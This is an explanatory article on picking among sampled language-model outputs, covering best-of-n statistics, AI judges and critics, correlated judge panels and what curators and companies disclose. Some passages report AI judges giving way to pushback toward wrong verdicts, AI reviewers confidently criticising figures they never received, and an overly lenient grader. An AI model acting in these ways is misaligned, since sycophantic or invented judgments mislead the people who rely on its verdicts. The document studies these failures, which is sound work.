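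Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI judge's findings about products, but only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set that people had labelled without seeing the flags. Agarwaal and colleagues can't say which figure is closer to the truth. The adverts in the main study probably contained more defects, and reviewers working alone miss things. When the AI judge had not flagged a product problem, usually only one reviewer noticed it.

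In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Reading the same critique may have made the ratings more similar, but four people are too few to show that it did.

Participants in these studies weren't told which output a curator preferred, but telling them would probably have a similar effect. The second reader should therefore see the finalists in random order, with the randomly chosen sample among them, and look up the facts independently.

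*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested whether language models keep their verdicts when someone pushes back. Of the verdicts that changed, 56% to 63% moved away from the right answer at every level of pressure but the strongest, where 70% did. After a single push, yes-or-no verdicts flipped three to four times as often as ratings on a scale. A curator who uses an AI judge should therefore ask for a rating and not argue with the judge.

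### What the rejected samples are good for

The rejected samples can show which claims are doubtful. Jain and colleagues had their AI fact-checker produce up to 50 verdicts on each sentence and measured confidence by the share that agreed. The majority verdict was right 60.5% of the time when no more than 62% agreed, and about 92% of the time on the remaining sentences.

A curator can similarly count how many of ten samples give the same date or cause. A claim that appears in only one sample is worth checking first, particularly if it makes that sample attractive. Agreement is weaker evidence in ordinary samples than in this experiment, where the model had searched the web for each verdict. Samples from one model can all repeat the same popular mistake.

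To measure the effect of picking, the curator compares the pick with a randomly chosen sample. They choose the sample's number before reading any of the outputs, then check the sample as carefully as the pick. One comparison is almost uninformative, but the average difference in accuracy over many prompts is the gain or loss from picking.

### Measuring your own curve

A curator who keeps whole batches can learn much more from them, including how accuracy would change with the number of samples. Repeatedly running best-of-n and checking each pick would measure this, but it uses n new samples every time. An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its web-browsing model, derives a more efficient method.

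The curator draws $N$ samples for a prompt and ranks them from least appealing (rank 1) to most appealing (rank $N$). Only then do they check each one for accuracy, scoring it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The estimated accuracy of best-of-$n$ is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, Q_i$$

where $Q_i$ is the accuracy of the sample with rank $i$. The fraction is the probability that this sample would win a random batch of $n$ taken from the $N$. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible batches. The sample of rank $i$ wins those in which the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ samples below it. The weights add up to 1, and the same $N$ checks serve for every value of $n$.

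Suppose a curator ranks six samples, and the checks show that the two least appealing and the fourth are right.

| Rank by appeal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Weight for n = 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.50 |
| Weight for n = 2 | 0 | 1/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 4/15 | 5/15 | 0.27 |
| Weight for n = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/20 | 3/20 | 6/20 | 10/20 | 0.15 |

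For n = 1 the estimate is the plain average, which is the accuracy expected from a randomly chosen sample. For n = 2 the right samples contribute 1/15 and 3/15, for a total of about 0.27. For n = 3 only the sample of rank 4 contributes, and the estimate falls to 0.15.

These results suggest that the curator's taste does harm, but a single prompt is very weak evidence. Three correct samples can be arranged among six ranks in 20 ways. If appeal were unrelated to accuracy, all 20 would be equally likely. Two of them give a result at least this bad for n = 2, and another two give one equally extreme in the opposite direction. So one prompt in five would produce a steep curve by luck alone.

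Averaging over 25 prompts reduces the typical chance error in the gap between n = 1 and n = 2 to about 0.03. This is small enough to detect a curator who prefers the right sample two times in three, which would raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.58. With six samples per prompt and one claim to check in each, the work takes about six hours. Questions whose answers are easy to look up take less time, but a curator who judges those well may still judge harder questions badly.

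To avoid spoiling the measurement, the curator must rank the samples before checking them, because knowing which are right will change which seem appealing. The check must also be independent of the curator's taste. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on separate data, as its check. This model's estimates predicted human preference well up to 64 samples, but the team expected them to become too optimistic with many more samples, as selection began to favour answers that the second model also overrated.

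The curve is least reliable at its right-hand end. The top-ranked sample has a weight of $n/N$, so when $n = N$ the estimate depends on one sample per prompt. Ranking at least twice as many samples as the curator usually draws keeps that weight at or below one half.

### How many samples to draw

If the curve of accuracy against number of samples rises, picking by appeal improves accuracy, and the curator can draw samples up to the point where the curve levels off. If it is flat, extra samples improve only style, and the pick is no more likely to be correct than a random sample. If it falls, the curator should check every sample or keep the first one. A curve can also rise and then fall, as it did for the reward model that Yu and colleagues tested on school mathematics, and the best number of samples is then the number at the peak. Each curve applies only to one curator, one model and one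 kind of question.

A good check makes large batches safer. In the example above, the check passed 10% of wrong samples, and the most appealing sample that passed was wrong about 14% of the time with ten draws. With 100 draws, this rises to about 22%, because a larger batch contains more appealing errors that pass the check. If the check passes only 1% of wrong samples, the error rate with 100 draws is about 3%.

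A curator who can only judge a passage by whether it sounds right should draw few samples, perhaps two to five. Larger batches are reasonable when a program can be run against a full set of tests, when software can verify a proof, or when the claim is a date or quotation that anyone can look up. They are most useful when right answers are rare. If one sample in twenty is right, ten draws have a 40% chance of including a right one, and 100 draws have a 99% chance.

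Tests can catch faults only in the behaviour they cover, and the few that Wen and colleagues' evaluators wrote missed serious faults. Similarly, a proof checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but the curator still has to make sure that the statement is the one they meant.

### AI critics

Checking outputs by hand is slow, but a second model can do part of the work. The evidence suggests that it helps more when it finds material for a person to judge than when it gives a verdict itself.

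Jain and colleagues asked people to judge the accuracy of 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was unsure. People working alone judged 69.3% correctly. Seeing the AI's search results, with verbatim quotations from web pages, raised this to 73.3%. The quotations improved people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict would have been right, and did not lower it when the verdict would have been wrong. Other participants also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They did better still when the AI was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, so there was no reliable gain overall.

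When people from the same pool returned with more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate.

Recommendations can help if a person can trace them to a source. In the court study, Worledge and colleagues gave law students an AI assistant that assessed each legal requirement and highlighted the supporting passages in the case files. These students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students working alone. Gains were largest on requirements that involved searching long documents, so much of the benefit may have come from finding the right page. The students also had requirements that lawyers had set beforehand, which would not be available to a curator judging an original idea.

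People often miss an AI critic's mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and showed the ratings to experts. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They changed their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong AI rating as after seeing a correct one (21% against 17%).

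A critic can be too harsh or too lenient. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested language models as reviewers of hardware designs, found that they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved them more than any other change tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found excessive leniency in a Polish legal examination. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored every model-written answer higher than the examining committee had, giving 85 points to a weak answer and 90 to the best. It overlooked many of the legal and logical faults the committee listed. A lenient critic does more damage than a harsh one because its approval seems to confirm the pick.

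A critic's objections also need checking. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of research papers sometimes confidently criticized specific details of figures they had never received. This was rare, but a curator who believed such a criticism could discard a sound sample.

### When a grader's errors change the choice

A grader can be right most of the time and still lead a curator to the wrong option. Feng and colleagues showed this with rules for estimating how likely a model's answer is to be correct. They chose among the rules using an automatic grader that accepted an answer only if it matched a reference list exactly. Under the grader's labels, the average error of the chosen rules was 0.239 lower than that of the model's own stated confidence. Under labels from people who judged the same 141 answers, it was 0.103 higher than that of the stated confidence.

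The grader never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 42% of the right ones, mostly because they were worded differently or the list was incomplete or mistaken. Each rejection favoured whichever rule had given that answer less confidence. An error affects a choice only where it treats the options differently. Marking every sample down by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, but a grader that marks down unusual phrasing will keep choosing conventionally phrased samples, whatever their accuracy.

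Averaging several runs of the grader does not solve this, because it reduces the grader's random errors but not its consistent ones. The size of the effect is uncertain. The loss on a fresh set of questions was only 0.017, which could be chance, and the options were confidence rules, not passages of text.

Feng and colleagues also compared an AI judge that gave marks on a five-point scale with one that only named the type of error, which a fixed table then turned into a score. The five-point judge's consistent errors pushed against the human choice in 29 of 48 comparisons, and the other judge's did so in 4. A curator using an AI judge could ask it to name a specific fault in each sample instead of giving an overall mark.

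### Panels of AI judges

Using several judges looks like a remedy, because different models might make different mistakes. Recent measurements suggest that they mostly make the same ones. The usual way to express this is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. If $\rho = 0$, every judge counts in full. If $\rho$ is positive, the figure cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges there are.

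Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task.

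More capable judges also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of questions, about safety, their average accuracy was 71%, and their majority verdict was slightly less accurate.

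Using a more expensive judge model does little to improve accuracy either. Rao and Callison-Burch compared cheap classifier-style judges with language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much. When one of the cheap judges was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending the cheap judge's uncertain cases to an expensive one saved money but improved accuracy by less than three points at best.

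A panel of model judges can be more accurate than any single member, even when the judges share many errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) found this using 21 combinations of model and prompt to label product descriptions, which counted as only 2.6 independent judges. Judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families (a correlation of 0.53 versus 0.34), so adding another company's model is better than adding another prompt. For a curator, a panel's disagreement is probably more useful than its agreement, because it shows which samples to check by hand. *RTLReviewBench* recommends settling such disagreements by simulating the hardware design to test whether it works.

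## How to report picked text to readers

A curator who keeps the rejected samples can see how unusual the pick is, but readers normally see only the pick. The curator may overrate the model after seeing mostly its best passages, and readers have even less evidence to correct their impression.

### What one good sample shows

Suppose a model answers some question well 2% of the time. Someone who draws 100 answers has an 87% chance ($1-0.98^{100}$) of getting at least one good one. If they publish only one good answer, readers cannot distinguish the model from one that nearly always answers well.

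The table compares this model with one that answers well half the time. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the better model when the published answer is good.

| Samples drawn | Chance of at least one good answer, 2% model | Chance of at least one good answer, 50% model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| 10 | 18% | 99.9% | 5.5 |
| 30 | 45% | almost 100% | 2.2 |
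| 100 | 87% | almost 100% | 1.2 |

A good answer is strong evidence that it came from the better model if the curator drew only one sample, but almost no evidence if the curator picked it from 100. Readers who don't know how many samples the curator drew can't tell how strong the evidence is.

Knowing how many outputs the curator chose from lets readers rule out very low success rates. Suppose they reject any rate that would give less than a 5% chance of at least one good answer. A good answer from a single draw then rules out rates below 5%, while a good answer picked from 100 draws rules out only rates below about 1 in 2,000. Readers learn much more if the curator also reports how many outputs were good. Two good answers in 100 suggest a rate of about 2% and make a rate above 7% unlikely.

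All this assumes that the published answer is good. If the curator picked it for its appeal, it is almost certainly appealing, but readers don't know whether it is good in any other way.

### An experiment with machine-written poems

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested how picking outputs changes what readers conclude. They gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the first two lines of poems by professional poets such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it write the rest. One group of readers saw the poems the two researchers agreed were GPT-2's best for each opening, while the other saw poems chosen at random from the same outputs. Each reader saw ten pairs of poems, each with one written by a human and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 for telling them apart.

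Readers who saw randomly chosen machine poems told them from human poems in 6.55 pairs out of ten on average. Readers who saw machine poems picked by the researchers did so in 5.37, where guessing would give 5. The difference between the groups is well beyond chance. It is less certain that readers could not detect the picked poems at all, because 5.37 only narrowly missed the usual threshold for beating chance. Other readers, asked which poem they liked better, preferred the human poem in 6.69 pairs out of ten when the machine poem was random and in 6.23 when the researchers had picked it.

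An earlier experiment in the same paper used a smaller version of GPT-2, poems by untrained writers, and only machine poems that the researchers had selected. Readers were right 50.2% of the time. The later experiment shows that such a result can depend on who chose the poems, so the earlier one does not by itself show that people cannot tell GPT-2's poetry from a person's.

In the later experiment, the researchers told half of the readers who gave their preferences which poem came from the machine. Those readers chose the human poem about as often as the others did (6.44 pairs against 6.54). But the researchers did not tell them how the machine's poem had been chosen, so the result does not show whether readers allow for selection when they know about it.

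Readers who learn that a text is the best of 100 still have to work out what that implies, and few will. Printing random samples beside the picked text may work better, because readers can compare them directly. Researchers could test this by showing three groups the same picked text, the first with no note, the second with the number of samples drawn, and the third with random samples beside it.

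### What to disclose

| What the curator should state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, and how many others the curator tried | A prompt can supply much of the answer, and trying several prompts is another way of picking |
| The model, its version and settings such as temperature | Versions of one model can differ in accuracy, and nobody can repeat the draw without these details |
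| The number of samples drawn | It determines how strongly a good sample counts as evidence |
| Who chose the sample, and by what rule | A sample picked for its appeal supports a weaker conclusion than one picked by checking facts |
| Any edits, cuts or joins | Otherwise readers may credit the model with the curator's work |
| A few random samples, unedited | They show what the model usually writes |

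A short caption can cover most of this, as in this example: "I picked this as the clearest of 20 answers to the prompt below, from the stated model and version at temperature 1. I checked the dates and cut the last sentence. Answers 4, 11 and 17, chosen by random number, follow unedited."

When a curator picks paragraph by paragraph, selection is much stronger than in a single choice among the same number of samples, so the number of samples alone can mislead readers. The curator should report the number of choices and the number of candidates at each one. Samples from abandoned prompts count too, so five prompts with 20 samples each make 100 samples.

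Even three random samples are informative, as long as the curator selects them before reading any of the outputs. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, all three will fail 94% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a model that succeeds half the time.

### From uncurated poems to counting the failures

Complaints about undisclosed picking are older than chatbots. Köbis and Mossink mention a critic who accused *The Economist* of "cherry picking" the most coherent and funny replies from its interview with GPT-2.

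The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), includes an appendix that readers can compare with such showpieces. It prints four poems in the style of Wallace Stevens, which the researchers generated with "no additional editing or selection". They sampled at temperature 1 and restricted each draw to the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. They report cutting each text off where the model started a new title or drifted into commentary. They also say they first experimented with a few prompts, so the poems are uncurated only from the point at which the researchers settled on one.

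Researchers who study readers sometimes disclose this much when describing their methods. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment with Czech poems, gives the instruction the model received ("You are a proficient Czech poet") and the month the model wrote the continuations. The researchers also say that their samples do not show AI's full creative potential, because they aimed for the kind of text likely to dominate online platforms.

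Companies announcing results have been less consistent. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao complains that companies and others announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the human help and the computing cost. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". A declaration by mathematicians, computer scientists and historians also makes disclosing the use of AI one of its main demands, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

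OpenAI's practice changed within about two months. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts. The company put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

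In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and gave the total number of problems the model had received. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the total was roughly 4,000, and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, equal to about 9% of the number of problems. This is only a rough guide to the success rate, because some groups record progress rather than a solution, and OpenAI decided what was significant.

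OpenAI's disclosure was still partial. Its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing prompts and computing costs, but the company withheld the prompts and gave an average cost without figures for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure, that OpenAI named exceptions, and that a person had edited one write-up for readability. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that claims about a single agent solving problems from a single prompt should count as unverified until others can reproduce them with the model.

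### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies can also pick among models and publish only the highest score. Chatbot Arena, like Compar:IA, ranks models by visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several variants of a model there before release and withdraw scores if they wished. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

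If all 27 were equally good and each score contained an independent, normally distributed error, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. This is the optimizer's curse, and a reader who sees only that score can't adjust for the other 26.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the team that runs the leaderboard, disputes some of the paper's figures. It says that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%, and that the numbers behind a claimed gain of more than 100 points from private testing had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder, the team also defended testing before release as a legitimate way to find the variant that people like best, and said that the rankings reflect fresh votes.

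The defence is partly reasonable. If the winning variant collects new votes after release, and the ranking excludes the old ones, the luck in its test score no longer counts, and any remaining gain is a real increase in how much voters like the model. But readers often take the leaderboard as a guide to general ability, and this gain is in appeal. Publishing the number of variants would take the companies little effort and would let readers judge how far a high score might reflect selection.

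### Two totals for the same problems

Scores on mathematics tests also depend on the number of attempts. On *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight across both runs, so its score was 13% for one attempt or 17% for the two combined.

Epoch reported both kinds of total for its benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical statements posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call announced AI solutions "a numerator without a denominator", since nobody outside the companies knows which problems the models failed to solve. Bloom chose the 68 statements beforehand. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It had one attempt per statement, with a limit of $300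 and 72 hours.

Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved anything. Epoch then made more attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different setups.

| | Fixed run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Statements solved at least once | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Computing cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Cost per statement solved | About $10,000 | Over $44,000 |

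The first column is an estimate of what one attempt achieves on a fixed budget. The second shows what the model could reach with about eleven times the money. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the second column is not a benchmark score.

Epoch also gives the number of attempts behind each success. GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in six attempts out of six and another in four out of four, but two others in only one attempt out of three. It failed in all 172 attempts at a further 56 statements. Someone who read only that an AI had disproved a conjecture dating from 1931 would not know how often the model failed.

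That disproof also tested Epoch's counting rule. The model first found it during the fixed run, when Epoch was measuring costs at another model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. At Astra's actual prices the attempt cost $405, so Epoch left it out of the official score and listed it among the additional results. A company that could choose its counting rule after seeing the results could easily have reported three.

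Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks later progress, separately lists solutions from the official runs, Epoch's other attempts and outsiders. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many through OpenAI's October release. The 3% score therefore describes one model on one budget, not a limit on what AI can do.

### When showing the best is fair

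Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's solutions to open problems "an existence proof", meaning they show that such results are possible. A correct proof is correct no matter how many attempts failed before it, so a reader who wants to know whether a model can produce one needs only the proof and a reliable check that it is correct.

Selection also supplies only a small part of what is in a good sample, as with the manual that Janus got from GPT-3. A curator who finds one sound argument among 100 samples has recognised an argument that the model wrote. The best sample may even be more relevant than the average one to readers who plan to draw several samples and pick one themselves, provided they can recognise a good one. For example, a novelist who always asks for ten openings cares about the best of the ten.

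Saying that a model "can" produce a text means little without the number of draws. A model that gives every text some probability can in principle produce any claim and its opposite. A reader who hopes to get another good answer needs to know whether the first took ten draws or ten million.

The caption also has to match what the curator checked. A verified proof shows that the model can produce a correct proof, but an explanation of consciousness that the curator found convincing shows only that the model can produce a convincing explanation. An accurate caption for it would be "The most convincing of 40 explanations", not "The model explains consciousness".
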